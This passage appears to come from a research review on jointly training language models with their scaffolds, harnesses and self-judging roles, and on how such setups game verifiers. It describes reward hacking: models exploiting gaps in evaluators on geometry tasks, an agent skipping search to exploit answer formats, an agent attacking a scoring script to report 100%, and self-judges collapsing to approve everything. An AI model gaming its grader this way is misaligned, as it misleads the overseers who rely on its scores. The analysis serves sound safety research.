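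The comparison with earlier work is also loose. Hebbar and colleagues put the previous best on LawBench at 45.0%, the score that Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Harness* for gpt-oss-120b in an automatically written scaffold. Lee, Nair and colleagues used a version of the task with 215 charges instead of 191, and they never trained the weights. They also hid the test results from the program that proposed scaffolds until the search was over. SIA's lead of 25.1 points includes the effects of these differences as well as any advantage of the method.

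On the other two tasks, the concern is how closely the score matches the goal. Speed is very nearly what a user wants from a kernel, but the verifier times it on one fixed input shape, so a kernel could be fast on that shape and slow on others. The rounding step in the denoising task is harder to judge. Hebbar and colleagues regard it as a biological constraint, because a cell contains a whole number of each molecule. But rounding also turns every estimate below one half into zero, and denoising is meant to recover weak signals that look like zeros. An outside evaluator would show whether the higher score reflects better data, for example by testing whether biologists can tell known cell types apart more easily in the rounded data.

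### The coupled Goodhart argument

Hebbar and colleagues make their argument about Goodhart's law in the limitations section of their paper, and they report no experiment that tests it. It runs as follows:

1. Scaffold search and weight training both try to raise the score from the same fixed verifier.
2. Each alters the conditions under which the other works. The search finds scaffolds that the current model can easily exploit, and the model trains on attempts made in a scaffold that will later change.
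3. The process settles at a Nash equilibrium between two optimisers that are "blind to each other's update history".
4. Such a pair need not do well with an unfamiliar scaffold or a different model. It can therefore look strong on the verifier and yet break when either half changes.

They call this a "coupled" variant of Goodhart's law, since the standard analyses assume a single optimiser.

The model and scaffold clearly influence each other in the second step. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for professional work, describes the same cycle, in which the scaffold shapes the experience that trains the model and the updated model prompts changes to the scaffold. The word "blind" is partly right, since SIA's Feedback-Agent doesn't receive a history of past weight updates, but it does read logs of how the current model behaves in the current scaffold.

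The conclusion is weaker than the name suggests, because it predicts only fragility, and a fragile pair may still be solving the tasks, like the invented model that relied on its scaffold's debugger. A single learner can exploit a verifier that makes mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found this with one model, though one of the four kinds of flawed verifier it tested did no harm. The argument therefore supports a new form of Goodhart's law only if a pair is more likely than either learner alone to find the verifier's mistakes, or finds worse ones.

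A Nash equilibrium between a scaffold and a set of weights doesn't by itself prove harm. If the pair achieves the highest score that any combination can reach, changing only one of them can't raise the score, so the pair is in Nash equilibrium. When the verifier is accurate, this equilibrium is exactly what the developers want.

It's also unclear whether SIA reached an equilibrium. In the reported results, it switched once per task, from updating the scaffold to updating the weights. To show an equilibrium, it would have to return to the scaffold and fail to improve it for the trained model. Even that would show only that Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't find any more useful edits.

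"Fragile under any perturbation" is too strong for some of these tasks. A finished kernel runs at the same speed whichever model and scaffold wrote it, so developers who want only the kernel would lose nothing if the pair later stopped working together.

### Are two optimisers really one?

A sceptic can object that nothing new happens when two optimisers share a score. If the weights $\theta$ and the scaffold $h$ are combined into one list of parameters, $\psi = (\theta, h)$, then SIA raises a single function of $\psi$ by changing part of the list at a time, a standard technique called coordinate ascent. The layers of a neural network also share a loss, and nobody treats them as separate optimisers that exploit it together.

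A policy's gap is its proxy score minus its true score. Wahi shows that if method B can reach every policy that method A can reach, the largest gap available to B is at least as large as the largest available to A. Adding weight training to scaffold search can therefore make worse exploits available, but so can any other extra freedom, such as a bigger model or a longer prompt.

CycleGAN also supports the sceptic, since its two translators developed their hidden code although one training procedure updates both at once.

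I think the sceptic is right about which exploits exist.

Any exploit that a scaffold and a model can carry out together is available to a single optimiser that controls both. But Wahi also points out that this comparison covers only which exploits are available, and that a search over a larger space may miss an exploit that a narrower search finds quickly. Changing the model and the scaffold in turn, by different methods, could still affect which exploits the system finds and how easily it escapes them.

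Training data go stale when the model and scaffold are updated in turn. If the model trains in scaffold $h_0$ to become $\theta_1$, and the search then replaces the scaffold with $h_1$, some of the habits $\theta_1$ learned in $h_0$ may be useless or harmful in $h_1$. An optimiser that moved both together in small steps would measure each step near the current state of both. *WHALE* attributes the weaker results of long training phases to this kind of over-adaptation, and in *JoMoHa* a long alternating run fell from 90.5% to 31.5%. In both cases the damage appeared as a lower score, so stale data look more like a cause of poor performance than of exploitation.

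The two methods also search differently. A language model that rewrites a scaffold can add a cache, a new tool or access to a folder in one edit. Weight training can't do that, but it can make the model routinely do something it used to do once in a thousand attempts. In a small example from SIA's denoising run, the first round of weight training produced the rounding step that scaffold search had missed. An exploit that needs both a new file and a model that routinely reads it could plausibly be easy for the pair to find and hard for either method alone, but neither SIA's results nor Wahi's analysis demonstrates this.

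The model and its scaffold are optimised by different search methods, so a safeguard designed for one may not cover the other. Developers often penalise a model in training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Limiting the length of scaffold edits gives no comparable guarantee, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially, as Wahi notes. Wahi adds that an edit that grants file access is not small if its main effect is to expose an answer key.

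Finally, alternation can get stuck where a joint optimiser would not. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how far the scaffold and the model have moved to a new message format, and let the score be

$$R(a,b) = a + b - 3|a - b|.$$

At $a = b = 1$ the score is 2. If only one half changes to 2, the score drops to 0, but if both do, it rises to 4. Every matched pair is an equilibrium, so a system that changes one half at a time and keeps only improvements stays at the first match it finds. This can keep a pair from reaching an exploit that requires both halves to change at once, but it can also keep a pair in an exploit it has already found.

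### A system that can edit its own evaluator

SIA's verifier stays fixed. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system, HASE, in which the learner can also edit part of its grader. HASE trains one small model, Qwen3-8B, both to solve tasks and to edit selected files in its own scaffold. On two geometry tasks, these files include a *local evaluator*, which supplies the reward during training. The model cannot edit the *real-world evaluator*, which sits outside the scaffold and which Luo and colleagues assume is always correct.

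A model with this much freedom could earn a high reward by making the local evaluator accept anything. HASE counters this with a review at the end of each phase, which is a block of one or more rounds of training. During a phase, an edit affects only the attempt in which the model made it. At the end, the system sends selected solutions to the real-world evaluator and adds any that the local evaluator scored wrongly to a *mismatch set*. It accepts an edit to the local evaluator only if the edit resolves more mismatches without causing errors on cases the evaluator already handled correctly. The model's reward for such an edit is proportional to the improvement in agreement and is zero when there are no mismatches.

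This decouples the learner from its grader, because a more lenient evaluator doesn't increase the model's reward. The past mismatches help anchor the local evaluator to the real-world one, but in every mismatch that Luo and colleagues describe, the local evaluator had accepted an invalid solution. An evaluator that rejected everything would agree with the real-world evaluator on all of them, so the review also needs valid solutions among its other cases. Luo and colleagues caution that agreement on past mismatches doesn't guarantee correct scores on future solutions.

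Edits to prompts, memory and retrieval code go through a different review. An edit that raised the score in its own attempt becomes a candidate, and the system tests the most promising candidates on validation examples before keeping one. On a task of diagnosing diseases from symptom descriptions, this test uses the original Qwen3-8B, not the version in training. Because of this partner swap, an edit that helps only the trained model is unlikely to pass.

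### The hacking that HASE found

One geometry task is to pack circles into a square without overlaps. The initial local evaluator checked that the numbers were valid but not whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model exploited this in the first two phases and earned a proxy score of 35.46, while the real-world evaluator gave 0. The first accepted repair added both missing checks, and both evaluators then gave a score of 2.607.

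Later the model found solutions whose circles overlapped very slightly, because the repaired evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to $10^{-8}$ while the task allowed only $10^{-12}$. The real-world evaluator again gave 0 because the solutions were invalid, though such tiny overlaps could have added almost nothing to the score. After a second repair, the model reached 2.635983, which matches the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. Evidently, being rewarded for cheating in two phases had not stopped the model from finding strong, valid solutions.

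The other task, the Heilbronn problem, is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Luo and colleagues deliberately left out the check that the points lie inside the outer triangle. The model placed points far outside it and scored 0.027076 on the local evaluator and 0 on the real-world one. A repair then added the missing check.

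This exploit was surprisingly weak. With no boundary, the model could have spread the points arbitrarily far apart and earned an enormous score, but its cheating solution scored less than the valid solution it found later, at 0.036082. As Wahi warns, a learner can exploit a flaw in its grader far less than the flaw allows.

In both cases, people had left gaps in the evaluator before training started, and a single model found them. Later edits to the evaluators closed the gaps. Neither case therefore shows two learners creating an exploit together. HASE is better evidence that outside feedback can repair a grader than that co-adaptation corrupts one.

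In their main ablation, Luo and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose weights stayed frozen, using the Heilbronn task. Both versions repaired the evaluator. The frozen version levelled off at a valid score of 0.021880, while the full system reached 0.036082, about 65% higher. Weight training therefore helped the model find better solutions, but it wasn't needed for the repair. They report no ablation that removes the phase-level review or the real-world evaluator, so their results don't show how far the model would have gone if it had been free to change its grader.

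The disease task is a cleaner measure of performance than SIA's LawBench result, because Luo and colleagues froze the scaffold before the final test and kept the test cases out of training and review. Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% with five examples in its prompt, and HASE scored 86.98%. Lee and colleagues obtained 86.8% with the much larger gpt-oss-120b, a difference of less than one of the 212 test cases.

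### Putting an evaluator out of reach

HASE's protection depends on developers preventing the model from accessing the real-world evaluator. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming projects, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a restricted account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. It also stops the agent's processes before computing the reward. These restrictions would block the hypothetical exploit in which a scaffold leaves the expected outputs in a temporary file, if they also applied to the scaffold.

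An evaluator can be wrong even if the agent cannot change it. An agent might memorise the answers to public tests, for instance, so *Multi-step SWE* also includes altered versions whose expected outputs the agent has never seen. In a task where the model writes programs to predict share prices, Luo and colleagues kept the financial evaluator fixed because they considered such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically, but they added a check for programs that read future prices. The check changes all the data after a given day and rejects any program whose predictions up to that day change as a result.

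### Predictions that remain untested

Fragility would be the easiest part of the coupled argument to test. Experimenters could run SIA's trained model in the initial scaffold and in one that somebody else wrote, and the original model in the final scaffold. If the argument is right, performance should drop sharply in each case. They would also need an outside evaluator to tell exploitation from ordinary specialisation.

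Testing whether two learners exploit a verifier more than one does would take a larger experiment. It would start from a verifier with a known flaw and give equal budgets to scaffold search alone, weight training alone and the two in alternation. If the coupled argument is right, the gap between proxy score and quality should be largest under alternation. A fourth arm would change the scaffold and weights together, to test the sceptic's expectation that this does just as badly as alternation. HASE's geometry tasks would suit this experiment because they come with planted flaws and an exact measure of validity.

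The effect of the schedule is also an open question. Hebbar and colleagues propose switching between scaffold and weights more often, mainly so that the system reacts sooner when progress stalls. If stale training data contribute to exploitation, more frequent switching should also narrow the gap between proxy score and quality. *WHALE* found that short phases gave better accuracy than long ones but did not measure that gap.

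## A model and a harness writer that stopped working together

Hebbar and colleagues predicted that a model and scaffold improved against the same verifier would break if either one changed, but they did not test this by swapping either one. *JoMoHa*, from November 2026, reports such a swap for a different system. In that system, two language models of about nine billion parameters each, the Engineer and the Solver, share one task reward. The Engineer writes the harness, a program that tracks the task and guides the Solver as it works.

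### An alternating run that collapsed

The diagnosis uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. As a baseline, the researchers trained the Engineer and the Solver in long, separate phases. The pair's success rate started at 83.0%, rose to 90.5% after one stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

Both models changed at every stage, so we can't tell from these figures what went wrong. The Solver or the harnesses might have got worse, or the two might have stopped working well together. To find out, the researchers ran the Solvers saved at the second and third stages both with the harness saved at the second stage, $h_2$, and with no learned harness.

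| Solver | No harness | With $h_2$ | Effect of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | 82.5 | 78.5 | −4.0 |
| later | 48.0 | 31.0 | −17.0 |
| change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

Let $S(\theta,h)$ be the success rate of Solver $\theta$ with harness $h$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no harness. The effect of $h_2$ on a Solver is $\Delta(\theta) = S(\theta,h_2) - S(\theta,\varnothing)$, so a Solver's score with the harness is its score alone plus $\Delta(\theta)$. Subtracting the earlier Solver's score from the later one's gives

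$$S(\theta_3,h_2)-S(\theta_2,h_2) = \underbrace{S(\theta_3,\varnothing)-S(\theta_2,\varnothing)}_{-34.5} + \underbrace{\Delta(\theta_3)-\Delta(\theta_2)}_{-13.0} = -47.5.$$

The first part is ability that the Solver lost even when it worked alone. The second part, 13 points, is lost compatibility. A worse harness can't explain this part, because $h_2$ is the same program in both rows. It equals the interaction $I$ between adding the harness and training the Solver further: $31.0 - 48.0 - 78.5 + 82.5 = -13.0$. In the invented example of mutual exploitation, the interaction was +33.

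Compatibility accounts for 27% of the fall when it is measured in percentage points, but about 42% on a logarithmic scale, which reflects proportional losses. Using $h_2$ reduced the earlier Solver's successes by only 5%, but the later Solver's by 35%.

The training run also never went through the 47.5-point fall, because it had replaced $h_2$ with $h_3$ by the third stage. The later Solver scored 48.5% with $h_3$, about the same as with no harness, so the new harness no longer did any damage but didn't help either. The run's score fell 30 points at this stage, from 78.5% to 48.5%, and the Solver's loss of ability is more than large enough to account for that drop.

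It is less clear why the Solver lost so much ability. The results fit *JoMoHa*'s suggestion that poor harnesses spoiled the Solver's training experience, but no experiment isolates this cause. Training the Solver without any learned harness ended at 89.5%, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably ruin it. Over-adaptation to one harness doesn't fully explain the loss, because an over-adapted Solver would still do well with that harness, and the later Solver scored no higher than 48.5% in any of the three conditions.

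### A sponge that was already clean

One task shows that a harness can become harmful without changing. The Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The earlier Solver took 16 turns alone and 14 with $h_2$. The later Solver took 14 turns alone but reached the 50-turn limit with $h_2$.

The cause was a bug in how $h_2$ looked up the last action. The program stored the action in a nested record, so the correct expression was `ctx["action"]["final_action"]`. Instead, $h_2$ called `ctx.get("action.final_action")`, which looks for a single entry with a dot in its name. No such entry existed, so Python's `get` returned an empty value without raising an error, and the harness missed the completed cleaning. A second update could also erase earlier evidence about what the Solver was carrying. The guidance kept directing the Solver to find and clean the sponge, and the Solver looped until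 time ran out.

The earlier Solver finished in 14 turns despite the same bug, and *JoMoHa* doesn't explain how. That Solver may have followed the harness's guidance less closely. If so, the harness's mistakes would do more harm to a Solver that follows it more closely.

Across the evaluation set, adding $h_2$ to the later Solver turned 18.0% of tasks from success to failure and 1.0% from failure to success. Other failures were unrelated to the harness. In one, the later Solver, working alone, cleaned a potato and carried it to the right place but never put it down.

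*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "brain-body mismatch", with the model as the brain and the harness as the body. As an easily computed warning sign, the paper proposes the share of the model's turns that breach the harness's interface, for example with a malformed output or a call to a missing tool. This would catch a model that writes tool calls in XML when the harness expects JSON. It would probably miss the sponge bug, since the Solver's commands could be well formed while the harness's record of the task was wrong. The paper doesn't claim that the measure covers everything. In one of its comparisons, a model trained under its initial harness had almost no interface errors, yet it identified the decisive mistake in other agents' logs at most 35% of the time.

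### Harm without a fooled grader

Because the score fell, the alternating run is an example of harmful co-adaptation rather than mutual exploitation. ALFWorld rewards the Solver for completing the chore, which is almost exactly what the designers wanted, and nothing suggests that the pair had found a flaw in the grader.

The run does support the part of Hebbar and colleagues' argument about fragility. The bug in $h_2$ became serious because the Solver changed. A developer who tested $h_2$ only with the earlier Solver would have seen a loss of 4 points and a program that sometimes saved a couple of turns.

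Removing $h_2$ repaired only part of the damage, raising the later Solver from 31.0% to 48.0%, still far below the earlier Solver's 82.5%. The same could happen after real exploitation. If developers delete the part of a scaffold that exposes an answer key, they may be left with a model that has spent its training copying answers and has become worse at the task.

### Four devices that keep the learners in step

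The full JoMoHa system updates both models from the same attempts. Each model has a critic, a network that predicts how well an attempt will go. Training reinforces what the model did when the outcome beats the prediction and discourages it when the outcome falls short. This works badly if the prediction doesn't account for the other model, because each model then gets credit or blame for the other's changes. JoMoHa adds four mechanisms to plain joint training.

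*Context* gives each critic a short summary of the attempt's conditions, including the task's identifier and the training version. The Engineer and the Solver don't receive this summary.

*ValueNorm* handles differences in scale between the Engineer's and the Solver's returns. The two models share a task reward, but their total returns differ because the Engineer writes once per attempt while the Solver acts over many turns, and because each has its own penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. JoMoHa rescales each critic's target $G$ to $(G-m)/\sigma$, using a separate running mean $m$ and spread $\sigma$ for each model.

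*Peer* weights each attempt a model learns from by how likely its partner is to behave the same way now, compared with when the attempt was recorded. The weight is the probability of the partner's recorded output under the partner's current policy, divided by its probability at the time of recording, and JoMoHa keeps the weight between 0.5 and 2. If the Solver is now 0.7 times as likely to act as it did, the attempt counts 0.7 times as much towards the Engineer's update.

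*Schedule* repeats a cycle of two joint rounds and one round that updates only the Solver, so the Solver gets three updates for every two of the Engineer's. The Engineer still writes new harnesses in the Solver-only rounds, so the Solver doesn't settle on a single program.

Plain joint training reached 88.5%. Adding one device raised this to 91.5% for ValueNorm, 92.0% for Peer, 92.0% for Schedule and 92.5% for Context, and adding all four reached 97.0%. The separate gains add up to 14 points, but the combined gain is 8.5, so either the devices' effects overlap or the 100% maximum limits the combined gain. *JoMoHa* doesn't report results with only three of the four devices, which would show whether all four are necessary to reach 97.0%.

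Plain joint training scored 88.5%, slightly worse than training the Solver alone (89.5%) and worse than training it while an untrained Engineer kept writing new harnesses (90.5%). Training the Engineer helped only with the devices in place. Plain joint training still scored far above the alternating run (31.5%). If the two runs used otherwise similar settings, most of the recovery came from updating both models on the same attempts.

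The researchers then repeated the swap on the finished system, with Solvers and harnesses saved at rounds 48 and 144. (This is a mild form of cross-play, in which testers pair agents that didn't train together.)

| Harness | Solver from round 48 | Solver from round 144 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| from round 48 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| from round 144 | 95.0 | 96.5 |

The older harness added 5.0 points for the Solver of its own time and still helped the later one here, adding 3.5. The interaction is therefore $-1.5$, compared with $-13.0$ in the alternating run. The newer harness added 5.0 points for both Solvers. These Solvers also changed much less than those in the alternating run, which makes compatibility easier to keep.

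### Shorter phases and older partners

*WHALE* keeps the alternation but makes each phase short. It trains the model on its own successful attempts, then has Claude Opus 4.7 search for a better harness, and repeats. The table gives each schedule's best test accuracy on questions that need a search engine and on competition mathematics. Phase lengths are measured in passes through the training data and rounds of harness search.

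| Schedule | Search questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| one long phase each | 43.02 | 15.63 |
| 1.0 passes, 10 rounds | 45.93 | 24.79 |
| 0.6 passes, 6 rounds | 48.34 | 24.79 |
| 0.2 passes, 6 rounds | 50.09 | 28.33 |
| 0.2 passes, 2 rounds | 46.63 | 16.67 |
| adaptive | 52.82 | 26.46 |

Shorter phases helped until the harness search became too short to separate good harnesses from those that scored well by chance. In the mathematics run with two rounds of search, the system accepted a harness whose score was due in large part to chance, the model adapted to it, and the run became unstable. The adaptive schedule ends each phase when that phase's training score stops improving. On both tasks, it settled on phase lengths close to the best fixed lengths.

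All of these figures are somewhat inflated, because *WHALE* picks each run's best point by its test accuracy, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems. The 9-point gap between the main schedule (0.6 passes, 6 rounds) and the long phases is still too large to dismiss easily. When *JoMoHa* ran WHALE on ALFWorld with the same number of interactions, WHALE scored 80.5% and JoMoHa scored 97.0%. The two systems differ in training method as well as schedule, since WHALE uses no reinforcement learning and never trains its harness writer.

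Su and colleagues instead keep every old model and harness in an archive and reuse them. On a task of writing database queries within a user's access rights, they tested every harness with every saved model. The model from round 3 made many interface errors with the harnesses from rounds 4 to 9, but it made the fewest of any model with the final harness, and that pair got the best score of the run, so compatibility had not simply declined with time. On the task of finding mistakes in agents' logs, a version of their system restricted to the latest generation got worse at round 4 and finished with the lowest accuracy at locating the decisive mistake.

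### Keeping a harness only if it scores better

Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VACE*, add a test before each new harness takes effect. After a block of reinforcement learning, their system uses the logs of failed attempts to propose one revision of the harness. It then runs the updated model on the same validation tasks with the old harness $H$ and the new one $H'$, and keeps $H'$ only if

$$\hat R(W,H') > \hat R(W,H),$$

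where $W$ is the updated model and $\hat R$ its average validation score. This is a small partner swap, repeated at every step.

The system proposed 44 revisions in response to observed failures, but only 25 passed, while 2 tied and 17 lowered the score. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, the gated system scored 45.26%, alternation without the gate scored 40.67%, and training the weights alone scored 38.83%. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, they scored 75.19%, 68.25% and 66.10% respectively.

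The advantage over ungated alternation on OfficeQA is five of the 109 test questions, and each method had only one training run. The gate's decisions are noisier still. The first revision it accepted on OfficeQA raised the validation score from 41.51% to 45.28%, which is two questions out of 53. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the noise and acknowledge that reusing the same validation tasks can favour harnesses that happen to suit those tasks.

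The gate doesn't cover the weights, so the system keeps each weight update even if it lowers the validation score. On OfficeQA, this let the score fall from a peak of 60.37% to 47.17% by the end. A gate like this would therefore have done little about the larger part of the loss in JoMoHa's alternating run, which was the 34.5-point drop in Solver ability.

In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) require each change to the harness to reduce the failures it targets without lowering the score on a separate set of tasks. Over two rounds of repairing the harness and then training the model, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 58.5% to 73.5% and then 78.9%.

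Chen and colleagues also name a risk, "harness debt", in which a model trained inside a helpful scaffold comes to rely on it. They argue that their method reduces this debt because accuracy rises each round, but accuracy could also rise if the model relied on its harness more and more. Testing each trained model without its harness would settle the question, as it did for JoMoHa's Solvers, but they don't report such a test.

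### Whether the same verifier can catch exploitation

A gate of this kind can reject a harness that doesn't suit the current model, but it can't detect exploitation, because exploitation raises the score that the gate checks. In the invented example, the new model scores 49 with the old scaffold and 80 with the new one, which leaves the expected outputs in a file. VACE's rule would accept the new scaffold because the score rises by 31 points, even though quality falls from 49 to 45.

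The gate could still block this exploit if the scaffold changed first. The old model scores 48 with the new scaffold and 50 with the old one, so the gate would reject the new scaffold. But VACE keeps every weight update, so the model could learn its file-reading habit first, even though this lowers the score by one point. The gate would then accept the new scaffold.

*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) reports a case from a system that edits a harness and puts each edit through two checks. A language model critic compares the edit's claimed benefit with the agent's logs, and a fixed rule rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had already solved. In the tenth round on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, an edit passed both checks and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. An analysis of the logs one round later showed that most of the newly solved tasks came from a genuine repair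 to the search tool. On the rest, the agent had skipped the search and exploited regularities in the answer format that the verifier accepted. The system then restricted the tool to tasks where it could check the output against a second source.

This was visible in the logs, but the score alone looked like progress. The model's weights were frozen in that run, so the run is evidence about gates, not about two systems learning together. In separate runs that also trained the model, the best accuracy rose from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. *HarnessX* measured these gains on the same tasks and with the same verifier used for improvement, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement was real.

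The fixed rule also missed gradual damage. On telecom customer-service dialogues, the system added one reminder after another to the harness, and the sixth cut the success rate from 94.7% to 80.7%. The agent had two attempts at each task and passed if either worked. If its chance of success on one attempt drops from 90% to 60%, it still passes 84% of the time, down from 99%, so a single check will often show no change.

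Fresh tasks help against cheating that depends on particular tasks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that harnesses sometimes contained hard-coded details of the search tasks, which got them accepted on those tasks but couldn't transfer to others. When the experimenters deliberately removed the isolation around the evaluation, the agent targeted the scoring script directly, and the run reported 100% on every measure. *Evo-Bench* (2026) guards against both problems. The model that edits the harness may read validation answers, but the agent that attempts the tasks gets a copy of each task without the answers. The final evaluation starts only after the harness is frozen.

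Even unseen tasks can share a weakness with the tasks already seen. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a benchmark's tasks usually have the same file layout and formatting, so a harness that relies on these will also do well on held-out tasks. In the OfficeQA documents, for example, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A harness could learn to look there without getting better at reading documents.

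Zhu and colleagues' test changes the format of the tasks but keeps the tasks themselves. On 21 held-out programming tasks, a harness from HarnessEvolve, the method that VACE adapts for its own revisions, had gained 8.57 points over the initial harness. After the format change, the gain was 3.81. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which searches for such changes during training, kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. This is weak evidence, because HarnessEvolve's loss equals one task in 21. The result was clearer on a synthetic benchmark with known shortcuts. After Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts, their harness scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.27%. However, the format test doesn't change the scoring rule, so a harness that exploits a flaw in the scorer could keep its whole gain.

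## Models trained on their own verdicts

The checks in the last section all depend on a verifier that training doesn't change. For many tasks developers don't have one, and having a second model score every attempt takes a lot of compute. But a model that can write answers can usually judge them too, so some developers let it score its own work and train it on those scores. The writer and the judge then share one set of weights, so any update meant for one also changes the other.

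### Two ways to raise a self-awarded score

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains Command R7B, a language model from Cohere, on its own verdicts. Before training, another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". In the simplest version of the reward, a response that meets two of these three requirements earns two thirds of a point. During training, Command R7B writes the responses and answers the checklist questions about them.

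Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and then gives it the score $R_\theta(y)$. Training tries to raise the average score $J(\theta)$. The gradient of $J$, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{write differently}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla R_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{judge differently}}$$

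The first part makes the model write more of what the judge already scores highly. The second makes the judge give higher scores to what the model already writes. This second part is zero if the judge is separate, because $R$ then doesn't depend on $\theta$. If the model and judge share weights, training can raise the reward without improving the writing, because a judge that approves everything gives every answer full marks, which better writing can't beat. Dash and colleagues call this *always-yes collapse*.

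The measure of quality was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. When the model trained on its own verdicts without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, even though its measured reward improved.

A judge that gives every answer full marks doesn't fully explain a fall that large. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets full marks, none is above average, and the model should stop learning rather than lose 19 points. So the judge probably began scoring some bad answers above good ones before it collapsed, or the shared updates damaged the writing directly. Dash and colleagues did not retest the judge on a fixed probe, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. One comparison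 suggests that the changing judge caused the fall. When a frozen copy of the starting model judged the answers, the score after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost exactly where it began, though that run was only half as long.

### Gold examples, replay and a penalty for saying yes

Soft-SVeRL, the stabilised version of this method, has the judge vote several times on each checklist question and adds three safeguards.

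A *gold example* pairs an answer with a checklist question and the known correct verdict. The model trains as a judge on these examples while also training as a writer, which helps keep its verdicts accurate.

*Replay* adds the model's own recent answers to this training. If at least 75% of the judge's votes on a question are yes, the answer becomes a positive example, and if at most 37.5% are yes, it becomes a negative one. The system discards anything in between. With three votes, only a unanimous yes makes a positive example. Replay trains the judge on the kind of answer it currently has to score, but the labels are the model's own, so replay will reinforce any mistake that the judge makes confidently.

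The *anti-collapse penalty* lowers the rate of yes votes on checklist questions for answers that the judge has not passed in full. It discourages correct yes votes as well as wrong ones. For example, if an answer has the required three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty also discourages the two yes votes that were right. It can't reverse a complete collapse, because it applies only to failed answers and a judge that passes everything leaves none. The gold examples would still move such a judge away from passing everything.

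With gold examples, three votes per question and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model reached 74.77% on IFEval. Reducing the weight to 0.1 gave 75.56%, adding replay gave 76.27%, and raising the number of votes to eight gave 77.02%. Each step raised the score by about four prompts out of 541, so it is hard to say which matters most. All these runs kept the gold examples and some penalty, so they don't show what happens without either.

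These runs also lasted only 100 steps, whereas the collapse took 400, so they show that a stabilised model can improve for a while when trained on its own verdicts, but not that it avoids the collapse. Training with a separate and more capable judge, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, worked much better, bringing Command R7B to 82.41% after 200 steps.

### When a program can check the answer

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, also train one model to write and to judge, but the judge's scores never reward the writer. The task is programming, and the writer's reward depends only on whether its program passes a set of tests. As a judge, the model sees two programs, $A$ and $B$, and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. The tests then show whether the judge was right. With $y = 1$ for a correct program and $y = 0$ for an incorrect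 one, the judge earns

$$r = \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\left[\,|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\,\right]\,\left(1 - |v_i - y_i|\right).$$

The term in square brackets is a cut-off, so a score earns nothing unless it is within 0.2 of the truth.

Without the cut-off, the judge learned to give every program a score of about 0.5, which is never badly wrong but isn't useful. Singh and colleagues call this the "Safe Bet Collapse". A judge with any skill could do better by giving more extreme scores. If a program has a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average without the cut-off, while a score of 0.5 earns 0.5. But when half the programs are correct, a judge that can't tell them apart earns 0.5 on average whatever scores it gives, so it has no incentive to move away from the middle. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns zero, so the judge has to score above or below 0.5 to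 earn anything. In a variant that judges one program at a time, leaving out the cut-off also made the model worse at writing programs, which suggests that damage to one role can spread to the other.

The second danger, described earlier, is that a judge trained on pairs of wrong programs earns easy rewards if the writer submits blank ones. Blank programs fail the tests, but the writer's training compares attempts at the same problem, so the tests have no effect on it when every attempt fails. On hard problems, the judge's reward could therefore change the shared weights with nothing to counter it. Singh and colleagues report no measurements of this loop, so its strength in practice is unclear.

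To prevent this, they train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. The drawback is that a lenient judge would lose the most reward on pairs where both programs are wrong. Without those pairs, a judge that gives every program full marks earns at least half the maximum reward on every pair.

With both rules in place, sharing weights seems to have helped. On three programming benchmarks, the jointly trained model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, with the same budget of eight outputs per problem. Singh and colleagues also found that the judge did better when it trained on the writer's current programs than on programs collected before training, which is the intended effect of co-adaptation.

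### Four versions of an image generator

Most pictures cannot be checked with a test suite. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied models that both draw pictures and answer questions about them. Such a model can judge a picture from its latent, a compressed numerical form, without first turning it into pixels, so its own verdicts take much less computation than an outside judge's. Chen and Pan use the term *self-verifier capture* for training in which these verdicts become more favourable while outside scores fall.

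Their main experiments use Scale-RAE, a generator with about 3.9 billion parameters. Training changes only *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to the base weights. The experiments compare four versions, formed from two choices.

The first choice is what the judge measures. A *semantic* judge scores the latent by how strongly the model answers "Yes" when asked whether it matches the prompt. A *denoising* judge adds noise to the latent and measures how well the model can remove it, which reflects the model's confidence more than the picture's meaning.

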